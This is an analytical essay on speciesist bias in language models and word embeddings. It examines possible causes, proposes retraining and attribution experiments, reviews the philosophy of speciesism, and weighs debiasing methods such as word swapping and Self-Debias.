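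How well a model distinguishes a word's meanings depends on how closely those meanings are related. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, including "chicken" and "lamb", and asked people to rate how similar a noun's meaning was in two sentences. They compared the ratings with cosine similarities from several models. For Word2Vec, they averaged the vectors of all the words in each sentence.

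| Measure | Same meaning | Related meanings | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Word2Vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| BERT Large | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

BERT clearly separated unrelated meanings, such as a magazine for reading and a magazine for bullets, so it should have little trouble telling "turkey" the bird from "Turkey" the country. For related meanings, the average similarity was only slightly lower than for two uses with the same meaning. The bird and its meat are related meanings, so BERT may well mix them up. But these are averages over many kinds of words, and Haber and Poesio found that BERT separated some kinds of related meanings well and consistently failed on others.

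But double meanings are a poor explanation for "slaughtered". If they were the cause, the word should appear for "chicken" and "turkey" but not for "pig" and "cow", and in BERT it appears for all four. "Slaughtered" also describes what people do to the live animal, whereas they slice, grind or roast the meat. And the templates contain "a chicken", which usually means the bird, since people ask for "some chicken" when they want the meat.

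Other words in the lists do seem to come from cooking. RoBERTa's top five for "turkey" include "processed" and "ground", and ground turkey is a common American ingredient. ALBERT's "sliced" and "crisp" for turkeys probably have the same origin. Nobody seems to argue that English treats chickens worse than pigs just because it acquired a separate word, "pork", for pig meat. That would follow if using one word for an animal and its meat were itself speciesist, which is possible because a shared word blurs the line between someone and something.

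The studies based on word vectors are more exposed to this problem. Leach and colleagues used 19 words for farmed animals. Setting aside insults, only "pig", "pigs", "cow", "cows" and "sheep" have neither a common food meaning nor an unrelated second meaning, such as the "calf" of the leg. ("Chick" is also slang for a young woman.) Researchers could repeat the comparison with only these five words. If the gap between farmed and companion animals stayed the same, double meanings would not be the cause. The result would be noisy with so few words, but still informative.

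### Insults aimed at people

*Counter discourses and the relationship between humans and other animals* lists "dog", "pig" and "snake" as animal names that people often use as insults. Researchers check the output of language models against HurtLex, a list of hurtful words that has a category called "ANIMAL". Some of what the models learned about "pig" therefore probably comes from sentences about people.

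Insults alone can't explain the pejorative associations of farmed animals' names. People also use "dog" as an insult, yet Hagendorff and colleagues found it closer to words like "cute" and "love", while farmed animals were mostly closer to words like "ugly". Insults could still explain part of the difference, because there is much more affectionate writing about real dogs than about real pigs to outweigh them. Comparing pigs with sheep, goats and hens would be a better test, since people farm all of them but "pig" is the harshest insult.

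Idioms have a similar effect. In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka searched 73,285 titles of papers on language processing and found 154 with an animal's name. They judged 22 of these harmful to animals, including titles with "Lipstick on a Pig" and "Killing Four Birds with Two Stones". The second phrase is figurative, but it still puts "birds" next to "killing".

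Takeshita and Rzepka would not accept insults as a rival explanation. In their view, animal insults hurt animals as well as people, and they work partly because people already regard animals as inferior. This view has some merit, but people also call each other lions and eagles as praise, so comparing someone to an animal is not insulting in itself. Each insult depends on a stereotype about one species, and the stereotype is often false. Jepson credits Dunayer and Stibbe with the observation that chickens are not cowardly and that rats do not rat on each other.

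Animal insults are evidence that English speakers rank species, at least as sources of metaphor. They are weaker evidence about how much speakers care what happens to the animals, because someone can call a politician a snake and still be fond of snakes.

HurtLex could help separate the two effects. A researcher could take the names in its "ANIMAL" category, sample sentences containing them from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and count how often each name refers to a person. If the names most often used for people also had the most negative vectors, insults would be a likely cause.

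### Does the model add something of its own?

BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT all learned from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, but they gave different words for the same animals. For example, only BERT had obscenities among its top five words. Takeshita and colleagues argue that the training text is unlikely to explain this and that the models probably amplified small differences in it.

The models can't all perfectly mirror the same text. But they also differ in size, design and training method, any of which could explain why their outputs differ. A cleaner test would be to train the same model several times on the same text from different random starting points. If obscenities appeared for "dog" in only one copy of BERT, they would be an accident of training.

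Disagreement between models also doesn't show that any of them exaggerates. One may exaggerate while another tones the pattern down. To find out, a researcher has to measure the same thing in the text and in the model. For "slaughtered", the calculation could be

added = log [p(slaughtered | pig) / p(slaughtered | dog)] in the model − log [p(slaughtered | pig) / p(slaughtered | dog)] in the text

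Here p(slaughtered | pig) is the probability that "slaughtered" completes a phrase like "the pig was ___". In an invented example, the word fills the blank in the text 2% of the time for pigs and 0.1% for dogs, a ratio of 20, and the model gives it probabilities of 3% and 0.05%, a ratio of 60. The result is log 3, or about 1.1, because the model has tripled the ratio. Zero would mean that the model mirrors the text, and a negative number would mean that it reduces the difference. None of the 2022 studies made this comparison for words about killing.

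Leach and colleagues provide better evidence that the basic ranking of animals doesn't come from one program's quirks. They combined results from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText on seven sources of English, and pets scored above farmed animals on average. But all such methods may share some faults, such as sensitivity to how common a word is, that agreement between them would not reveal.

### Four kinds of cause

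Takeshita and colleagues sort the possible causes with a scheme that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. It has four categories:

- Label bias means that the labels people attach to training examples differ from the ideal.
- Selection bias means that the training text itself differs from the ideal text.
- Overamplification means that the text is almost ideal but the model magnifies small differences in it.
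- Semantic bias means unintended or undesirable associations and social stereotypes in the model's representation of words.

They rule out label bias for the four masked language models, because no one labels the text these models learn from. Label bias is a real possibility for Delphi, the model of moral judgement. One of Delphi's sources, Social Chemistry 101, contains 292,000 rules of thumb about behaviour, and 2,332 of these mention an animal or a meat. One of them reads "It's smart to keep chickens as a source of food."

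Takeshita and colleagues mainly suspect selection bias, but the term is too broad to work as an explanation. What counts as selection bias depends on the ideal text, which for them is text that links animals much less strongly with negative concepts or speciesist language than with positive concepts or non-speciesist language. By that standard, a euphemism in a meat company's brochure, an accurate report on slaughter and a quarrel in a novel could all count as selection bias, even though they are among the explanations that most need to be distinguished.

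Overamplification doesn't fit well either. Under the scheme, it applies when the text is already close to ideal, but Takeshita and colleagues think current English text is speciesist. A model could still exaggerate a bias that is already large, but the definition doesn't cover that case. Semantic bias is more a description of the result than a cause of it. The scheme is more useful for its original purpose in the paper, which is to decide where to intervene. Improving labels, changing the text and changing the training are separate tasks, whatever the full explanation for the bias.

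### Experiments that could decide

The most direct way to test for double meanings is to mark each "chicken" in the training text as a bird, a meat or a person, then train GloVe with a different vector for each. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) compares BERT's vectors for words in SemCor, a collection of text in which each word is labeled with its meaning. Those labels could help train a program to mark the training text automatically. Since BERT seems to separate related meanings only slightly on average, people would need to check a good sample of the program's labels by hand.

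Retraining the models on edited text would test the other explanations. One version could leave out sentences that use animal names for people, and another could replace "harvested" with "killed" wherever the object is an animal. A third could leave out as many sentences as the first, chosen at random, to show how much the vectors change when any text is removed. If the association between "pig" and negative words moved much closer to that of "dog" with the first version but not with the third, insults would be a large part of the cause.

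Takeshita and colleagues propose, as a remedy, training models on news and web pages that ethical vegans tend to write. This could also serve as a test. Such a model would probably predict "who" more often and "harvested" less often. It might also link chickens with slaughter more strongly than BERT does, because vegans write about slaughter a lot. If so, that would show that the instrumental association can come from facts and choice of topic, without any contempt for chickens. It would also suggest that choosing kinder authors may not remove the association.

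They are more doubtful about swapping words, a standard method for gender bias in which a program exchanges "he" and "she" throughout the text. It isn't clear what the counterpart of a pig would be. Exchanging "pig" and "dog" would fill the text with false statements about dog farms, so it would be a poor way to build a product. It would be quite informative as an experiment, though, because a model that learned only from the text should then treat dogs as BERT now treats pigs. Any difference in treatment that didn't switch would have to come from something else, such as related words like "pork" and "puppy" that the program didn't swap.

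*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to trace an association in GloVe vectors back to particular documents. For each document, the researchers estimated how the vectors would change if it were missing from the training corpus, then recalculated the WEAT effect size, d. The change in d is that document's contribution to the bias. They tried this on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and retrained GloVe without selected documents to check the estimates.

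For animals, a researcher could rank documents by how much each one widens the gap between "pig" and "dog", and read the top few hundred. Market reports would suggest that the gap reflects facts about farming, while recipes would suggest double meanings and angry dialogue would suggest insults. If the top documents were a mixture, the sizes of their contributions would give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from each source. The method would be harder to apply to BERT, which is much larger and has no single vector per word.

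None of the three groups that reported speciesist bias in 2022 retrained a model on altered text or traced an association to its source. In 2024, Takeshita and Rzepka wrote in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* that they had not yet measured how much of the pretraining text describes speciesist practices or uses speciesist language. Measuring this would be a sensible first step because it requires no new model.

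## How the findings differ from those about human groups

Retraining a model on edited text would work just as well for studying racism or sexism, because a model such as GloVe learns all its associations in the same way. The 2022 research groups also took most of their methods from work on race and gender, and the 2017 association test gave about the same effect size for insects as for African-American names. Researchers therefore can't distinguish speciesist bias from racist bias by the numbers alone.

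In people too, speciesist attitudes tend to go with ethnic prejudice, according to psychological research that Hagendorff and colleagues cite. A trait called social dominance orientation, the desire for some groups to dominate others, connects the two. In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka conclude from this link that if language models reinforce speciesist attitudes, they may reinforce racist and sexist ones too, so removing the speciesist bias would also benefit humans.

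I doubt that this follows if the two attitudes are linked by a common cause. Suppose that a liking for hierarchy makes someone look down on both immigrants and pigs. A text that makes this person kinder to pigs may not change their liking for hierarchy, or their view of immigrants. To test this, an experiment would have to change one attitude and then measure the other. The research also studied people rather than texts. To look for the same link in English text, a researcher could train separate word vectors on each of a few hundred newspapers or authors and check whether those with the largest gap between racial groups also have the largest gap between dogs and pigs.

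### A bias that most people share

Most people say they reject racism, but most also accept eating pigs. A researcher who finds a racist association in a model can therefore call it a fault by the standards of most of the model's users. Hagendorff and colleagues can't do this for associations about pigs, and they acknowledge in their preprint that speciesist biases differ "empirically (not normatively)" from racist and sexist ones. They mean that far fewer people object to speciesism, but that it is still wrong.

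A model can aim to predict English as people write it, or as they would write it if they had the right attitudes. The second aim is fairly clear for gender, because people who disagree about a great deal agree that a nurse's sex shouldn't affect a job application.

For animals, someone has to choose which ideal a model should reflect. Nobody farms pigs in one ideal, while in another pigs live outdoors and farmers kill them painlessly. Many people would accept something close to current farming without the worst cruelty. Models built for these worlds would complete "The pigs were ___" differently, and the only majority that could settle the choice holds the views critics want to change.

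The ideal is hard to apply to text even if everyone accepts the critics' ethics. Hagendorff and colleagues want image collections to be realistic, and their reason applies to text too. If a customer asked what happens to hens when they stop laying, a language model with no link between chickens and slaughter might say that they are kept comfortably until they die of old age. By that reasoning, developers should probably keep the association with "slaughtered", which is the best-supported instrumental association, and concentrate on insults and on euphemisms like "harvested".

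### Is it wrong to favour humans?

Singer's case against speciesism rests on a principle of equal consideration. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets it out in three steps:

1. We should give equal consideration to like interests.
2. If so, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and other animals.
3. Therefore, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and other animals.

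Jaquet gives the example of a man, Hugh, who enjoys Chopin, and a pig, Pete, who enjoys wallowing in mud. Even when the two pleasures are equally good for each of them, a speciesist gives Hugh's more weight because Hugh is human.

Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. As Jaquet reconstructs the objection, it depends on what "like" means in Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. If two interests are alike when they matter equally to someone's well-being, the principle has counterexamples. Many people think, for instance, that an innocent prisoner's suffering matters more than the equal suffering of a prisoner guilty of a horrible crime. If two interests are alike only when they match in every morally relevant way, the principle avoids such counterexamples, but then Singer has to assume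 that species is not morally relevant, which is what he set out to prove.

Singer replied that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, for example because punishment deters crime. Jaquet answers, correctly I think, that this misses the point, since the intuition is that deserved suffering matters less, whether or not punishment is useful. Jaquet still rejects speciesism, but for another reason. Species membership is a merely biological property, like eye or skin colour, and such properties shouldn't affect how much someone's interests count.

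Horta argues that people who simply assert that humans count for more assume what they need to prove, and that those who appeal to a capacity such as reason, or to a relationship, pick out something that some humans lack.

Kagan answers that most people are not speciesists but "modal personists", who give more weight to anyone who is, or could have been, rational and self-aware. In an example from one of his lectures, reported in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Superman belongs to another species, yet nobody thinks that he matters less. The view also gives more weight to a human who lost the capacity for reason through an injury at birth, because that person could have had it. It is harder to apply to someone with a severe genetic impairment, because it is unclear that the same person could have existed without the impairment. In *Why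 Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer accepts that a related view, which favours members of species whose typical adults are persons, is not speciesism. He adds that natural law philosophers have long defended this related view and that it already has many critics.

If Kagan is right that most people give special weight to personhood rather than species, the gap that Leach and colleagues found between words for humans and words for animals may not be evidence of speciesism. Words for elves, hobbits and Vulcans, who are persons but not human, could be used to test this. If the gap depends on species, these words should score closer to words for animals on concern and value. If it depends on personhood, they should score closer to "man" and "woman". The vectors trained on film and television scripts would be a good place to start.

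Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, offers a more direct defence of favouring humans. He argues that we can favour them because they matter more to us, without believing that they matter more to the universe. He also thinks that the comparison with racism fails, because racists who were challenged to justify themselves had to invent facts about intelligence or character, while "It's a human being" needs no such support. People who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help without asking how clever those inside are.

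Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies and propose to rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would resist under a banner like "Stand up for human beings". Williams takes this to show that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, although we rarely need to state it. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams's position against Singer and others.

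The example shows that such loyalty makes sense, but not that it is a good thing. Williams allows that people can argue about its merits, as they can about loyalty to a nation. Loyalty is also a better reason for helping your own side than for harming others. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, but he has almost as much reason not to kill the stranger's daughter as not to kill his own. Williams counts sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook. So his argument could justify writing with more concern about people than about pigs, but it does little to justify how farmers treat most pigs.

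### Why dogs and pigs are an easier comparison

The table shows what each view implies about humans, dogs and pigs.

| View | Reason to favour humans over pigs | Reason to favour dogs over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Singer: equal interests count equally | None, if the interests are equal | None, if the interests are equal |
| Williams: loyalty to one's own species | Yes | None |
| Kagan: actual and possible persons count for more | Yes | None, unless dogs are closer to being persons |
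| Special duties to those close to us | Perhaps | Only for one's own dog |

A critic who calls the gap between dogs and pigs unfair needs to claim only that similar animals deserve similar consideration and that dogs and pigs are similar enough. Someone who puts humans first can accept both claims. The critic would also have to rebut the arguments of Williams and Kagan to call the gap between humans and pigs unfair. This is a good reason to compare mostly farmed animals with companion animals, as Hagendorff and colleagues do.

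The remaining defence of the preference for dogs is that people have relationships with them. As Jaquet points out, a father owes his daughter special consideration, but this doesn't make her interests matter more in general. Similarly, a woman may owe more to her own dog than to a pig, but that gives her no reason to rank other people's dogs above pigs.

However, people's relationships with individual animals could explain the word vectors without anyone ranking dogs above pigs. Suppose every dog owner writes fondly about their own dog and has no opinion about dogs in general. Few people live with a pig, so the training corpus would contain much more affection for dogs. The vector for "dog", learned from all these sentences, would end up closer to "love" than the vector for "pig", although no writer did anything unfair. A researcher could test this by removing sentences with phrases like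 "my dog" and "our cat", retraining the vectors, and checking how much of the gap remains.

### Who could come to harm

Bias about people can harm them directly. If a model links engineering with men, software built on it may mark down a woman who applies for an engineering job. Hagendorff and colleagues think that AI in finance, health care and policing is unlikely to be directly biased against animals. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, argue that AI ethics often neglects animals, and set out a framework of ways AI could harm them. But pigs can't read a chatbot's answers, so a word association can harm them only by affecting how people treat them, unless disrespect is itself a harm.

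Takeshita and colleagues suggest that people who read speciesist text may pick up an implicit bias, which then harms animals. They base this on an analogy with sexist language, which research suggests is bad for women. The analogy may not hold, because most readers already eat meat, and text that calls slaughter "processing" can't do much to persuade people who have no objection to slaughter. Such wording might matter more for people who are starting to have doubts. Researchers could test this by giving some readers an article about a pig farm that says "killed" and others the same article with "harvested" instead, then letting them all choose lunch from a menu. If a large sample chose the same meals either way, this kind of harm would look small.

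Hagendorff and colleagues give a more concrete example. They assume that people who search for "animal charities" mostly find organisations for cats and dogs, which would draw donations away from farmed animals. They could not examine the search companies' systems, so they present this as a likely effect, not a finding. Anyone can check the search results by counting the charities on the first page, but it is harder to show that searchers would otherwise have given money to help chickens.

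The *Nautilus* article *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* gives another example, a legal tool that treats animals as property because most legal texts do. This might help keep the law as it is, but telling a farmer's lawyer that cows are not property would usually be bad advice.

Vegans are the people most obviously at risk. Takeshita and colleagues argue that text presenting animals as food will offend vegans and vegetarians who oppose speciesism, that they may stop using the technology, and that dismissing this as unimportant would be discrimination. Recommending a steak to someone who has mentioned being vegan is certainly a poor answer. But the study offers no figures on whether vegans do give up on chatbots, which would be easy to check. In the British experiments by Leach and Dhont, even most vegetarians were less keen on a person who called an animal "someone", so ordinary wording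 probably doesn't offend many of them. If offence to vegans were the only harm, a setting for vegan users would solve the problem without changing anything for pigs.

Takeshita and colleagues hold that demeaning language about animals is wrong in itself, even if the animals never notice it. No experiment can test this claim, because it doesn't depend on the language having any effect. The best support for it comes from similar cases, such as mocking a man with severe dementia behind his back. Many people think this is wrong even if he couldn't understand the joke and nobody else will ever hear of it. If they are right, mocking a pig could be wrong too, provided the pig has the kind of standing that makes mockery wrong, which people who accept speciesism will deny.

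This argument applies to insults and perhaps euphemisms, but not to a plain statement that people slaughter pigs. It also fits badly with Singer's utilitarianism, which holds that an insult does no wrong if it affects nobody's well-being. A utilitarian critic of language models therefore needs evidence that the output changes what people do, and there is little so far.

### Why swapping words doesn't work

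Word swapping, the standard remedy for gender bias, is called counterfactual data augmentation when the program adds the swapped sentences to the original text. The model then sees "She is an engineer" as often as "He is an engineer". The aim is to make the two probabilities equal for any word w that has nothing to do with sex:

p(w | sentence with "he") = p(w | sentence with "she")

This works because the new sentence is nearly always one that could be true, and because most people agree that a fair model should treat both versions alike. A programmer can list the exceptions, such as "She gave birth".

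Exchanging the words for two species usually makes a sentence implausible, whereas this is the exception with human groups. For example, exchanging "pig" and "woman" produces "The farmer weighed the woman before slaughter" and "The pig signed the lease." Even if "pig" had a clear counterpart, equal probabilities would be the wrong aim. Takeshita and Rzepka point out that a model without speciesist bias should not produce the same text about humans and other animals. Someone can believe that a pig's pain matters as much as a woman's without wanting a model to treat both as equally likely to sign a lease.

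A narrower swap might work. Singer's principle concerns equal interests, so a program could swap animals only in sentences about interests they share. "The dog screamed when the door crushed its leg" makes as much sense with "pig". If a model continues the dog sentence with sympathy and the pig sentence with a remark about lost income, the difference is hard to defend. Someone would have to decide which interests are equal, but that is a smaller problem than finding a counterpart for every sentence about pigs.

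Takeshita and colleagues also suggest training on more varied text, because RoBERTa, which had the largest training corpus of their four models, linked animals with a wider variety of words. This is weak support, since RoBERTa's words for pigs still included "harvested" and "peeled". Their other suggestions include methods that don't need a list of biased words, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model relies less on any single pattern. But dropout would weaken the link between cows and milk as readily as a link between cows and an insult.

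Self-Debias, which Schick and colleagues published in 2021, is more selective. The program runs the model twice, once on the plain text and once after a sentence such as "The following text treats animals as objects". Words that become more probable the second time are suspect. For these words, the program multiplies the original probability by

e^(λ × (p_plain − p_suspect))

where λ sets how strong the correction is. In an invented example with λ = 50, "harvested" has a probability of 0.02 in the plain text and 0.06 after the warning. The factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the probability falls to about 0.003 before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If "killed" falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the program leaves it alone. The method depends on the model having learned what it means to treat animals as objects. An old model like BERT may not have, but current chat models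 probably have.

Takeshita and Rzepka would train models not to produce text that supports speciesist practices. The equivalent rule for racism is uncontroversial, but a rule against speciesism would presumably exclude chicken recipes, and few companies would sell a model with that restriction. A narrower rule against euphemisms would be easier to defend, because people who eat chicken can still prefer plain descriptions of how chickens are killed.

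### Who speaks for the animals?

Some researchers studying bias against LGBTQ+ people surveyed members of those communities and used the answers to find ways of reducing false stereotypes. Researchers can't survey other animals. Williams argues that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves in politics, but that humans will always have to act as trustees for other animals. He takes this as another sign that speciesism differs from racism. It could equally be a reason for more care, since the animals can never correct their trustees.

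Takeshita and Rzepka propose interviewing ethical vegans or employing them to label data. Vegans would notice things that other annotators miss, but they are poor substitutes for the animals because they lack the first-hand knowledge that a gay man, for example, has of which stereotypes hurt him. Vegans may also disagree about whether "slaughtered" is speciesist or honest. Takeshita and Rzepka also mention animal welfare science as a source. Preference tests can show whether a pig would rather have straw or more space, but they can't determine which words to use.

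Bias research has neglected animals. In January 2024, Takeshita and Rzepka searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, and found 5 results for "speciesism" and 11 for "anthropocentrism", compared with 1,690 for "sexism" and 2,380 for "racism". None of the 5 results for "speciesism" was about speciesism. These counts exaggerate the neglect a little, because a paper can discuss animals without using either term. A search for "animals" gave 6,720 results, too many for them to read. They also found that none of the widely used bias benchmarks they checked, including BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and HolisticBias, had a category for species.

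Other researchers had criticised a benchmark containing the sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon" because it has a spelling mistake, confuses nationality with race, and refers to an object, salmon, rather than a group of people. Takeshita and Rzepka complain that these critics overlooked the speciesism of eating salmon and of calling it an object. Most annotators would overlook it too, so anyone adding a species category to a benchmark would first have to decide whose judgement counts.

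Later researchers have partly filled the gap with dedicated tests such as SpeciesismBench (2025). They have done less to reduce the bias, and *Nautilus* finds no efforts for animals comparable to those that protect groups of humans.

### When people compare people to animals

Research on bias against people has studied comparisons to animals, because they are a common way to degrade people. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, studied how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They took the components of dehumanisation from social psychology and looked for signs of each in the text. They measured one component, comparison with vermin, by the cosine similarity between labels for the group and words like "rats" and "cockroaches". Overall, they found that the descriptions became more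 humanising over time.

In the vermin measure, closeness to "rat" indicates bias only because English speakers despise rats. A study of bias against people can therefore rely on the same low opinion of an animal that a study of speciesism criticises. The two studies are compatible, since a researcher can measure a prejudice without sharing it, but they could lead to conflicting remedies. If a developer removed every negative association from the vector for "rat" to reduce speciesist bias, software that uses the vector to detect hate speech might miss a post that calls immigrants rats.

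Models like BERT could avoid this problem because a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. A developer could correct "rat" only where it means the animal, not a person. This is difficult for some words, such as "bitch", which means a female dog and is also an insult to women. A model has to treat it as harmless on a dog breeder's website and as abuse in a message insulting a woman. Takeshita and colleagues mention the word but leave such overlaps between sexism and speciesism to future work.
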